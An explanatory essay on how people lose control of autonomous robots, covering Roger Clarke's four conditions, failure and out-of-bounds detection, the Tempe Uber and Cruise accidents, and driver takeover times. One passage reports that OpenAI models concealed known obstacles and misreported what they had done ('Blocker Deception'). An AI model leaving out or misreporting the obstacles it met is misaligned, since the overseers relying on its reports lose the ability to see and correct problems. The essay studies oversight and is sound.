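# When People Lose Control of Autonomous Robots

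## What it means to delegate a decision and to lose control of it

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and does it without a person directing each step. Robot lawnmowers, warehouse vehicles, drones and self-driving cars are all autonomous to some degree. People delegate decisions to these machines for reasons of speed, cost, precision and safety, and they usually expect to be able to take back control of them.

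In *What Drones Inherit from Their Ancestors*, the Australian information-technology scholar Roger Clarke (2014) argued that people lose control to a machine once any one of these conditions holds: the machine does not detect that circumstances are out of bounds, control cannot pass back to a person, there is no other way to do the task, or the decision has no rationale that people can understand. Testing that claim requires definitions of a robot, delegation and control.

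*Why the World Wants Controls over Artificial Intelligence* (Clarke, 2019) defines a robot as both a programmable computer and a machine with actuators, which are parts such as motors that change the world around it. A complete design also has sensors. These parts need not share a single body. Clarke counts a drone as one robot even though its computing may sit partly on board and partly in the pilot's equipment on the ground, with satellites supplying its position. He also includes air traffic control and electricity supply systems, because their parts together process data and act on the world. Robots defined this broadly differ in how easily people can control them, since an electricity grid is much harder to switch off than a lawnmower.

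A machine is automated when it performs a predetermined procedure or gives set responses to set stimuli. Autonomy in a person means the capacity to decide and act independently. In a machine, Clarke notes, it may be only a large stock of programmed responses, or it may extend to software that adjusts its responses as it handles cases, so that the same input produces a different action a month later. *The Politics of Robot Autonomy* (2017) distinguishes a technical sense of autonomy, tied to what programmers can achieve now, from a philosophical sense concerned with what robots may become. People can lose control of a robot that is autonomous only in the technical sense, even if it has no will of its own.

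Delegation means giving a machine authority to make a class of decisions while a person remains answerable for them. The practice is much older than robots. A shop manager delegates when he lets a clerk approve refunds, and Clarke remarks that one could see delegation to devices as a minor extension of the same principle. But a clerk will probably notice a strange case and take it to the manager, who can also ask the clerk for reasons or give the job to somebody else. The manager never had to ask for any of this. With a programmed device, somebody has to build it in or arrange for it, and Clarke's four conditions are roughly four ways of failing to do so.

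### Degrees of autonomy

There are several arrangements between doing a job by hand and leaving it wholly to a machine. Clarke distinguishes seven degrees, simplifying earlier models, including a 1978 scale by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. The last column below applies his scheme to an imaginary robot lawnmower and one decision, whether to cut the grass today.

| Degree | The machine | The person | The mower |
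|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | does nothing | acts | The owner looks at the lawn and pushes an old mower. |
| 2 | analyses options | decides among them | An app charts the height of the grass against the weather forecast. |
| 3 | advises on options | decides among them | The app rates this afternoon against Sunday. |
| 4 | recommends an action | approves or rejects it | The app proposes three o'clock and waits for a yes. |
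| 5 | announces an action | can veto it | The app announces three o'clock, and the mower starts unless the owner objects. |
| 6 | acts and informs | can interrupt or cancel | The mower starts and sends a message; the owner can stop it. |
| 7 | acts | does nothing | The mower starts, sends no message and takes no commands. |

The important difference is between degrees 4 and 5. If the owner is asleep, a mower at degree 5 cuts the grass, while one at degree 4 leaves it uncut because it needs the owner's approval. Clarke uses this difference as his threshold for autonomy, so a machine that cannot proceed until a person accepts its recommendation has none. Above the threshold he names three forms. Under overridable autonomy (degree 5) the person can prevent the act, under revocable autonomy (degree 6) the person can interrupt it, and under full autonomy (degree 7) the person has no opportunity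 to prevent it. At one point he calls both degrees 5 and 6 "revocable", but the narrower usage is clearer.

A single robot usually operates at several degrees of autonomy at once. In Clarke's example, an aircraft may keep itself level without the pilot being aware of it, hold a course towards a destination the pilot has set, manoeuvre to avoid a collision and in some cases land itself, while people still choose the mission. He thinks the degree should suit the kind of decision. Keeping an aircraft level may require corrections too fast for conscious human involvement, so degree 7 is appropriate there. Choosing the mission involves conflicts of value that, in his judgement, machines are not equipped to settle. We therefore have to ask how autonomous a robot is, and whether somebody has lost control of it, about a particular class of decisions rather than the robot as a whole.

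The scale also records only what a person is allowed to do. Clarke's definitions of the overridable and revocable forms require that the person have both the opportunity and the capacity to step in, and permission guarantees neither. Suppose the mower runs at degree 6 and travels half a metre per second. It sends its message, and the owner takes ten seconds to find the phone, read the screen and press stop. By then the mower has gone five metres. That is soon enough to prevent a badly cut lawn but too late to save a hedgehog two metres ahead, so where the hedgehog is concerned the mower is in effect at degree 7, even if the manual lists it at degree 6.

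Effective control is a person's ability to change what the machine does, in time and for good reason. Nominal control is formal authority over the machine without the ability to use that authority well. The hedgehog example shows how a lack of time makes control nominal. Clarke was more worried about a lack of understanding. He wrote that when the software cannot give a rationale for its decisions, operators may keep the power to direct a drone and still be "flying blind", with control that is "nominal not real".

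People can keep effective control of a machine without operating it directly. The University of York's guidance on the safety of autonomous systems describes progressively less direct ways of staying in control, from operating the machine, to intervening or overriding it, to having justified confidence in an automated off switch. On this view, people can be away from the controls as long as they have good reason to trust the off switch.

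### From Asimov's stories to drones

Clarke (1993) took from fiction the idea that people might hand over control and be unable to get it back. The two-part article *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* examines Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a long thought experiment in machine control. Asimov gave his robots three built-in laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. In story after story, these laws fail to produce the permanent human authority they seem to guarantee.

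In "Reason" (1941), a robot shuts the human crew out of the control room of the station where they work. The First Law requires it to keep them away from the controls because it can hold an energy beam steadier than they can, and an unsteady beam would hurt people. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines run the Earth's economy and deliberately make small errors so that people will go on believing that the machines are fallible and that humans still have a role. A robot psychologist in the story concludes that robots have "progressed beyond the possibility of detailed human control".

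Clarke drew two explanations from such plots. One is that the First Law outranks obedience, so a robot may refuse any order that it assesses as harmful. The other is that two people may give a robot contradictory orders of equal force. The robot would freeze if it waited for a reason to prefer one, so designers must let it choose arbitrarily, and nobody directs an arbitrary choice. Clarke concluded that no set of rules could reliably constrain what robots do. The stories are limited evidence for this, because a story can show that a set of rules permits a bad outcome but not how often it would occur, and Asimov chose his plots because things went wrong in them.

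When Clarke wrote about drones two decades later, his account no longer involved disobedience. He kept a joke from a late Asimov novel, in which a ship's captain excuses himself during an automated landing because he must go and "stare intelligently at the computer" or nobody will believe he is in charge. The captain has nothing to contribute to the landing, even though the ship is not disobeying anyone. Right after the joke, Clarke makes his claim about the conditions under which people lose control, and a machine that follows its program exactly can meet all of them.

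### Four conditions, any one of them enough

What each condition amounts to is clearest from the safeguards that Clarke recommended for drones, since each condition is what remains when a safeguard is missing. In paraphrase:

- Undetected out-of-bounds circumstances: the machine meets a situation in which nobody designed, trained or authorised it to decide, and it carries on as usual. Clarke's safeguard is that every drone must detect such boundary conditions.
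- No handback: the machine cannot transfer control to a person when it ought to.
- No alternative means: there is no other way to do the task, and people cannot go without it. The second half matters. Clarke accepts that some functions may have no substitute, provided that a human can willingly forgo them.
- No comprehensible rationale: nobody can obtain the reasons for a decision in a form that lets a person judge whether it is sound. Decisions that people cannot understand, he argues, they cannot control.

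The list has no separate condition for two other safeguards in the same recommendations, revocation and fallback. Revocation is a transfer of control that the person starts, unlike a handback, which the machine starts. Fallback is a planned default that limits harm when equipment or communications fail. A robot that never offers control back may still have a stop button within reach, so a missing handback may not by itself show that the person has lost control.

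Clarke claims that people have lost control if any of the four conditions above holds. Keeping control therefore requires all four to be absent, and three excellent safeguards do not make up for a missing fourth. Suppose each condition holds in 5 per cent of the situations a robot meets. If the four are independent, all are absent in about 81 per cent of situations (0.95 to the fourth power), and people lose control in nearly one in five. Independence is unlikely, because a learned program that is hard to explain may also be poor at recognising unfamiliar circumstances. The share of situations in which people lose control falls towards 5 per cent as the conditions overlap more, and reaches 20 per cent if they never coincide.

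The implication makes each of the four conditions sufficient for losing control, but it leaves open whether people can lose control when none of them holds. A case in which one condition holds and somebody is still plainly in control would show that the condition is not sufficient. The list would be incomplete if people lost control in a case where none of the conditions held.

### Control as a loop

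Both kinds of case need a definition of control that does not come from the list. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that much writing about losing control of AI never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and someone who wins the lottery by chance did not control the draw.

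Achieving goals reliably in a changing world requires a feedback loop, usually illustrated with a thermostat. Somebody sets a goal, such as keeping a room within two degrees of 20°C. The thermostat senses the temperature, compares it with the goal, and turns the heating up or down. It then senses the temperature again, which by now reflects the change in heating. Chin and colleagues divide this cycle into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and they include the comparison in decision-making.

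A complete control loop can still be too weak. A heater too small for a blizzard will fail however well its thermostat works, and so will a heater whose thermostat takes one reading a year. Ross Ashby, a cybernetician, stated the general principle in 1956 as the law of requisite variety, which says that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it will meet. If twelve disturbances each need a different response and the controller has only four, it will fail to correct at least eight of them. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do in operation. Effective variety has to match the disturbances. A powerful boiler configured never to exceed half power has plenty of intrinsic variety but perhaps too little effective variety.

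Delegating a task to a robot creates two control loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the mower controls how it cuts the grass. In the outer loop, the owner watches the mower, compares what it does with what they want, and changes its settings or stops it. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company similarly, as setting constraints and incentives for its drivers but leaving the driving to them. The owner loses control of the robot when the outer loop fails, even if the inner loop is working perfectly.

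Clarke's conditions can be placed on the outer loop, but this is only one possible interpretation, and it combines two separate pieces of work.

People can lose control of a delegated decision because they don't notice that circumstances have gone outside the bounds they set. Suppose the owner of a robot mower has sown a flower bed and the mower's sensors register the seedlings as grass. The mower finds them too tall, cuts them and reports a normal run, so an owner who relies on those reports doesn't know that anything is wrong. People can also notice a problem but be unable to act because the robot doesn't hand back control. The owner might see from the window exactly what is happening, but the mower will not release its controls until the cycle ends.

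It is harder to judge whether to override a robot without knowing the reason for its behavior. Suppose a robot mower leaves the same strip of lawn uncut every week. This could be a fault, or the software could be steering around soft ground where the wheels would sink. The owner can see the strip and override the mower, but can't tell whether doing so would make the lawn better or worse.

The lack of alternative means is a shortage of variety. Suppose a hospital dispenses drugs by robot and has closed its manual pharmacy. Staff notice that something is wrong, understand it, and have a working stop button, but they do not press it because patients need their drugs tonight. Stopping the robot is still part of the hospital's intrinsic variety but no longer part of its effective variety.

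The four conditions leave out the machine's goal, although Chin and colleagues treat being unable to set or reset goals as a way of losing control in its own right. They also leave out speed, which caused the hedgehog's death. In Chin and colleagues' account, control is also relative to a particular party. An owner may have no access to the mower's software while the manufacturer can rewrite it overnight, so a claim that "people have lost control" often needs to specify which people. And because the account defines control by results, a person might control an outcome without being able to redirect the machine that produces it. The theory of meaningful human control addresses this possibility by considering whether a machine responds to people's reasons.

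### Ceding control by choice, by drift and by accident

The four conditions describe a situation but not how people got into it. Clarke ended his discussion of robot autonomy by asking whether humans will keep control, give it up in a measured way, or "sleepwalk" into giving it up unconditionally.

Measured ceding of control is a choice, as with planetary rovers. Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone on Earth to steer a rover around a rock, so mission staff knowingly give up close control. This lets them decide beforehand what the rover may do alone and what its fallback should be when something fails. Clarke would allow such delegation only for structured decisions, those for which someone can write an explicit and adequate procedure.

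People can also lose control by drift, without ever deciding to give it up. A mower owner approves every recommendation for a year, switches the app from degree 4 to degree 5 to save effort, then mutes the notifications, then gives the old mower away. Each step is sensible, and at no point does the owner decide to give up control of the lawn. Organisations drift too. Clarke observed in 1993 that data-processing systems had become so integrated into operations that they constrained the ability of staff to question a machine's conclusions. Chin and colleagues point to work by Jan Kulveit and others on how whole economies, cultures and states could slip out of human influence through many small changes. Drift is hard to guard against because a safeguard is normally attached to a decision, such as a purchase or an approval, and no single decision here is large enough to prompt one.

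People lose control of a decision by accident when they authorise a machine to make one decision and it also makes another. One of the instructions that Clarke considers is for a drone to identify acts of violence and follow the people who committed them. An operator who gives this instruction may believe that they have delegated only the task of following people. But the drone must also decide what counts as violence, because the word has no agreed operational definition and the software has to apply one. It could follow two boys for wrestling in a park. Control can also be lost when the instruction is unambiguous, if a machine authorised to decide in one setting is moved to another and continues to make decisions there.

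## Failing to notice that circumstances are out of bounds

If an owner moves a robot mower from a suburban lawn to a mountain meadow, it will keep mowing unless it detects the change. A robot that does this meets the first of Clarke's four conditions, undetected out-of-bounds circumstances. But a robot can be inside one set of bounds and outside another.

### Three boundaries

The operational design domain is the set of written conditions, such as roads, weather and speed, in which the developers intend an automated system to work. The US Department of Transportation introduced the term for automated vehicles in 2016. The training range is the variety of circumstances in the data from which the software learned. Usually nobody has written it down, and it may be implicit in millions of images. The competence range is the set of circumstances in which the machine performs well, and people discover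 its limits by testing or by accident.

Imagine a mower whose manual allows slopes of up to 20 degrees, although the maker trained it on slopes of up to 30.

| Circumstances | Written domain | Training range | Competence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry blossom covers the lawn. No training image shows blossom, but the mower cuts well. | inside | outside | inside |
| The lawn slopes at 21 degrees, and the mower copes. | outside | inside | inside |
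| A hedgehog sits still in long grass. The training images include hedgehogs, but the software misses this one. | inside | inside | outside |

Robot arms run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, are much less reliable on tasks they weren't trained on. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures in such robots, gives success rates of 80 to 90 per cent on tasks that the models had trained on and 30 to 60 per cent on new ones. If an arm succeeds at about half of its unfamiliar tasks and doesn't detect that they are unfamiliar, its owner has little control over whether it succeeds and can't rely on it.

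Whether a robot does harm depends mostly on whether it is within its competence range, the set of circumstances it can handle. The limits of this range are also the hardest boundary for the robot's own systems to measure. Detectors therefore tend to check whether circumstances fall within the robot's written operating domain, or how far they are from its training data, and designers use the result as a guide to competence.

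### How a machine can detect that it is out of bounds

The simplest way to detect out-of-bounds circumstances is with a list of rules. Rules can prevent a mower from starting below freezing and stop it when its satellite position falls outside the garden. They can also test the sensors. If the wheels have turned far enough to cover two metres but the measured position has not changed, either a sensor is wrong or the wheels are slipping. Clarke advised that drone software should not treat any item of sensor data as fact, because sensors have error margins and need regular recalibration.

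The cars that Uber was testing in Arizona in 2018 could drive themselves only on routes that engineers had first driven by hand to build a detailed map. While driving, the automated system kept matching its surroundings to the map. Near the edge of the mapped area it sounded an alert, and it slowed down gradually if the human operator did not take over. Uber's written operating limits also excluded heavy rain and snow, but the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber left operators to enforce the weather limits themselves. An automatic check can cover only conditions that someone has foreseen and that a sensor can measure.

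Out-of-distribution detection is meant for conditions that nobody listed. It gives each new input a score for how unlike the training data it is. A neural network first converts a camera image into a list of numbers, called features, so that similar images get similar lists. The software then measures how far the new list lies from those of the training images. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

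d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new list of features, μ is the average list in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose a mower tracks only grass height and motor load, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The two have a correlation of 0.9 because tall grass is harder to cut. If both are one standard deviation above average, the distance is about 1.0, which is ordinary. If the load is the same but the grass is one standard deviation shorter than average, the distance is about 4.5. Neither reading is unusual alone, but short grass rarely puts this much load on the motor, so something may have jammed the blade.

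Disagreement among models is another sign of unfamiliar circumstances. Developers can train five networks on the same data from different random starting points. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers where examples are plentiful, but they can differ more where examples are scarce. If the five estimate the distance to a fence at between 1.9 and 2.1 metres, the mower can proceed, but if they range from half a metre to four metres, it should stop. Another method, which needs less computation, samples several possible actions from a single model and measures their spread. In the *SAFE* tests, generating ten actions instead of one still slowed two models by factors of 1.52 and 2.21. Comparing models also won't reveal errors they all share, such as when five networks trained on the same photographs all mistake seedlings for grass.

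Each of these scores needs a threshold, and conformal prediction is a method for setting one with a guarantee attached. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Run the robot successfully 99 times and record the highest score in each run.
2. Choose a tolerable rate of false alarms, α, say 5 per cent.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05), which is the 95th from the bottom. Call it q.
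4. In later runs, raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds q.

If a new successful run is the same sort of thing as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 95 is 95 per cent. In general,

P(score of a new successful run ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old runs and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. A change in conditions violates this assumption. Suppose the 99 runs took place in summer, and leaves raise the scores in autumn so that 30 per cent of successful runs exceed q. The false-alarm rate is then 30 per cent, whatever α the designer chose. This is a problem for an out-of-bounds detector, which is meant to find changed conditions. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a detector could satisfy it and still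 miss every failure.

### How well detection works

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in several settings no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution data, as judged by probably approximately correct learning, a standard theory of when a program can reach low error with high probability, given enough examples. The paper also identifies a condition that any learnable detection problem must satisfy. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be identical, as with the mower whose sensors register seedlings as grass, and then no score can separate them. More generally, a program that has only seen ordinary data has to guard against unfamiliar data that could look like almost anything.

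Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turned several negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires one number of examples to be enough for every problem in a class, while non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the problem. This is only partly reassuring for a robot's designer, who may still be unable to tell beforehand how much data a learnable detector needs.

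*SAFE* detects failures from the internal features of the model controlling a robot, on the idea that these features differ between runs that are going well and runs that are going badly, even across different tasks. A small network takes in the features at each moment and outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the running total of these numbers is the failure score. The researchers trained the network on successful and failed runs, labelled only by how each run ended, and tested it on tasks left out of training. They used several vision-language-action models in simulation and a real robot arm on 13 tasks. For the arm, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures per task and held out 3 tasks at a time.

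The table below gives average results from the simulations. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful run, so random scores would give 50.

| Method | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours (cosine) | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| Spread among ten sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 |
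| *SAFE*, simplest version | 81.4 | 78.0 |

Distance from familiar examples predicts failure well on familiar tasks but much less well on new ones. In one simulated test the Mahalanobis score fell from 88 to 53, barely better than guessing, even though the researchers had adapted the distance methods to learn from failures as well as successes. A new task is far from the familiar examples whether or not the arm is about to fail at it. Measuring the spread among sampled actions worked almost as well on new tasks as on familiar ones, but it was weaker to begin with and slows the robot down, whereas *SAFE* adds less than a millisecond.

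*SAFE* also did best on the real arm, but its score of 78 means that it rated the successful run as worse than the failed one in more than a fifth of comparisons. The researchers marked by hand when each failure began and found that the detector could often flag trouble early, potentially before the failure itself. In some of their examples, though, it flagged the problem after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip, which is still early enough to recover from a mistake like dropping a cup.

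A detector that learns from failures needs examples of them, and nobody can collect examples from circumstances that nobody has anticipated. Two recent detectors don't need examples of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a Mahalanobis distance with a check on whether the robot's successive plans agree, and it often outperformed detectors that require much more computation. In *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), researchers trained simple probes on successful demonstrations to estimate a task's progress from a model's internal features. The monitor raises an alarm when progress departs from the expected pattern, and it matched or beat *SAFE* at detecting failures. Progress is a better indication of competence than familiarity is, at least for tasks in which trouble shows up as delay. It may miss dangers that cause no delay, such as a car heading toward a person while making good progress along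 its route.

### Rare trouble and false alarms

The researchers collected equal numbers of successful and failed runs on the real arm. Robots in regular use should fail far less often, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

Suppose a robot is in trouble in 1 of every 10,000 minutes. Its detector raises an alarm in 99 per cent of the minutes when there is trouble and in 1 per cent of the minutes when there isn't. Over 10,000 minutes, about a week of continuous running, it gives an average of 0.99 true alarms and 99.99 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 102 is real.

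Catching all of the trouble would raise the share of alarms that are real only to about 1 in 101. The false-alarm rate matters more, and it would have to fall a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000 minutes, before about half of the alarms were real. A designer could try to achieve this by acting only on two alarms in a row. That would cut false alarms a hundredfold if they were independent, but an odd shadow that sets off one false alarm will probably set off another a minute later. Waiting for a second alarm also leaves less time to act.

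The harm from false alarms depends on what the robot does when an alarm sounds. A mower that pauses for five seconds a hundred times a week loses less than ten minutes. A car that brakes hard every hour or two for no reason could cause the kind of crashes that braking is meant to prevent, and Uber's engineers worried about this with their test cars.

### Tempe, 2018

In March 2018 one of those cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 10 p.m. The car was inside its written domain. It was travelling on a mapped route at just under its 45 mph limit, the road was dry and lit, and Uber had not restricted driving at night. The automated system reported no sensor or system faults during the trip.

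Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
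| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it could predict such a crossing only for an object that it had steadily classified as a pedestrian. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the classification changed. As she walked steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects, most of which appeared to be standing still or following the traffic. The car detected an object throughout but failed to recognise that it was a person crossing the road.

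The repeated reclassification was evidence that the software could not handle the situation, much like disagreement among models, but nothing in the car used it as such. If a simple check had counted the changes and triggered the brakes 2.7 seconds before impact, the car would have had about 50 metres left, on the NTSB's figures, and braking within the software's own limits would have stopped it in a little over 40. The same check would presumably also have stopped the car for harmless objects that were hard to classify.

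The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber, concerned about false alarms, had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking so that the system could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow it to brake at full force just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable.

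### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then pulled forward with her underneath. Koopman (2024), a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based his analysis of the accident on two reports commissioned by Cruise, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on who knew and said what, and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes.

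According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the first collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's report that the taxi made after that collision: it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. As a result, it kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop. The woman was injured but survived.

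Here the software detected that something had happened but responded in a way that suited a different event. Moving out of traffic is sensible after many minor collisions, but it is dangerous when somebody may be under the car. A detector that only distinguishes normal from abnormal circumstances would not have determined which response to use. The taxi did have enough information for a more cautious rule, because it had been tracking a person close by and could no longer locate her after an impact. A designer could have made losing track of a nearby person after an impact a reason to stay still, regardless of which part of the car the software identified as hit.

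People then failed to pass on what had happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the department said in part that the company had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the accident, that the taxi had pulled forward and dragged the pedestrian.

### Detecting trouble without reporting it

Machines can also fail to report problems. In Tempe, Uber had designed the software to wait a second after detecting an emergency before alerting the operator, and by then the alert was too late to be of use. AI agents that do office work or write code can omit problems from their reports even when nobody intended them to.

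OpenAI found this problem in two models it released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists it under the heading "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model acts as people intend, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Better detection does not help if the model has already found the obstacle. In September, OpenAI had dropped plans to release an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this model sometimes failed in testing to disclose accurately what it had and had not done.

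Suppose a mower finds a gate shut, leaves half the lawn uncut and reports that it has finished. Clarke's first condition does not hold, because the mower detected the problem, but an owner who relies on the report knows no more than if it had detected nothing. Conversely, a mower may fail to detect that it is cutting a flower bed, while the owner sees this from the window and presses stop. The condition then holds but the owner still has effective control, so the condition is not quite sufficient. Control is lost when no person or part of the machine that could act gets the information in time.

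Designers can avoid relying on a machine's own summary by sending people the evidence separately. The system can record a failed grasp or a missing file in a log that the owner reads, without passing it through the model that writes the report. But the owner then has to find the entry that matters among the harmless ones.

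## Handing control back to a person who can take it

A robot mower gets stuck on a slope, messages its owner and releases its brakes so that somebody can push it free. The owner is in the kitchen without their phone, and the mower rolls into the pond. It had detected and reported the problem, but nobody was there to take over.

The machine starts a handback, but it must release control and a person must be ready to take it. Clarke's second condition, no handback, most obviously describes a machine that never releases control. It should also cover a machine that releases control when nobody can take over, which may be worse. The mower, for example, would have stayed on the slope if it had kept its brakes on.

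### The time a handback needs

A person can take over from a machine only if four steps fit into the time that the hazard allows:

detect + alert + understand + act < time available

The machine has to detect the trouble and alert the person, who has to understand what is happening and then act. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) detects a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead, it will reach the lorry in 5 seconds if it keeps that speed.

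The driver has much less than five seconds to react, because the car needs distance to stop. Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres, so braking has to begin within 2.5 seconds. If the software takes half a second to detect the lorry and sound an alert, the driver has two seconds to look up, understand what is happening and press the pedal.

The car could also brake while it sounds the alert. Even at a gentler 4 metres per second squared, it would stop in about 113 metres, with more than 20 metres to spare, and the driver would not need to do anything. A handback is more useful for later decisions, such as how to get past the lorry. An emergency that leaves only a few seconds to act is a poor time for a handback if the machine has any safe response of its own.

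### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total, nearly all of them in driving simulators. It defined takeover time as the time from an alert, or from the critical event itself, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

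Much of the variation depended on how much time drivers had. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first, so taking longer can be a sign of care. Readiness also mattered. In experiments that compared the two directly, drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer than those who were not. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over, which suggests that practice helps. It also suggests that experiments with repeated takeovers make drivers look quicker than they would be on the road, where they may have to take over only once in several months.

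Averages are a poor basis for a safety limit. As Zhang and colleagues point out, collisions depend on the slowest drivers, including any who have fallen asleep. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency handbacks, such as a car might make before leaving a motorway. Twenty-six people drove in a simulator, and in one of two drives they read a newspaper while the car drove itself. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the simulated speed was 70 mph and the requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and the car would have travelled about 60 metres in the shortest time and about 800 in the longest. Reading made drivers slower and their times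 more varied.

The researchers concluded that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers rather than the average one. They also warned against applying lead times from emergency studies to routine handbacks. A driver who gets seven seconds' notice of a motorway exit may needlessly swerve or brake hard.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared simulator drivers with 12 people in a Tesla on English motorways. The median time to resume control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 on the road, though the slowest response on the road took 15.41 seconds. Both groups knew that they should take over only when they felt it was safe, so a driver who responded slowly may have been able to act sooner. Unlike an ordinary commuter half an hour into an uneventful journey, the Tesla drivers had taken extra driver training, had a safety driver beside them and received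 a request every minute or so.

Applied to the lorry, with half a second for detection and hard braking as soon as the driver responds, the figures give these results:

| Driver's response time | Where the figure comes from | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 s | the limit worked out above | The car just stops in time. |
| 2.25 s | average in urgent situations, Zhang and colleagues | It hits the lorry at 34 km/h. |
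| 2.72 s | average of all conditions, Zhang and colleagues | It hits the lorry at 58 km/h. |
| 3.08 s | median on the road, no emergency, Eriksson and colleagues | It hits the lorry at 71 km/h. |
| 4.56 s | median in the simulator, no emergency, Eriksson and colleagues | It hits the lorry at 108 km/h. |

The last two rows show what happens when a driver treats the alert as routine. They are pessimistic for an emergency, since most drivers would hurry if they could see the lorry. A driver who steers into an empty lane needs less distance than one who brakes, but has to know that the lane is empty.

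### Knowing what is going on

Takeover time ends at the driver's first action, whether or not that action is sensible. Several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers who had little time responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering sharply. To act well, a driver also needs situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver who looks up from a phone may see brake lights within a second, but it takes longer to work out that the traffic ahead is queuing for an exit and that the van on the left is about to pull out of the queue.

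Drivers may not notice that they have lost situation awareness. George Nasser, Ben Morrison and colleagues at Macquarie University had people drive about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation, and rate their own awareness. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports that people using automation felt more aware than those who were driving, but travelled further before reacting to hazards. This was true for both predictable hazards, such as a car that was indicating, and surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

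This may be because people who aren't steering have more time to look around, and they mistake this for knowing what matters. Whatever the cause, it would be unwise for a car to rely on drivers' own word that they are ready. Nasser attributes the slower reactions to drivers being "out of the loop". As they come to trust the car, they pay less attention to what it is doing and find it harder to take back control.

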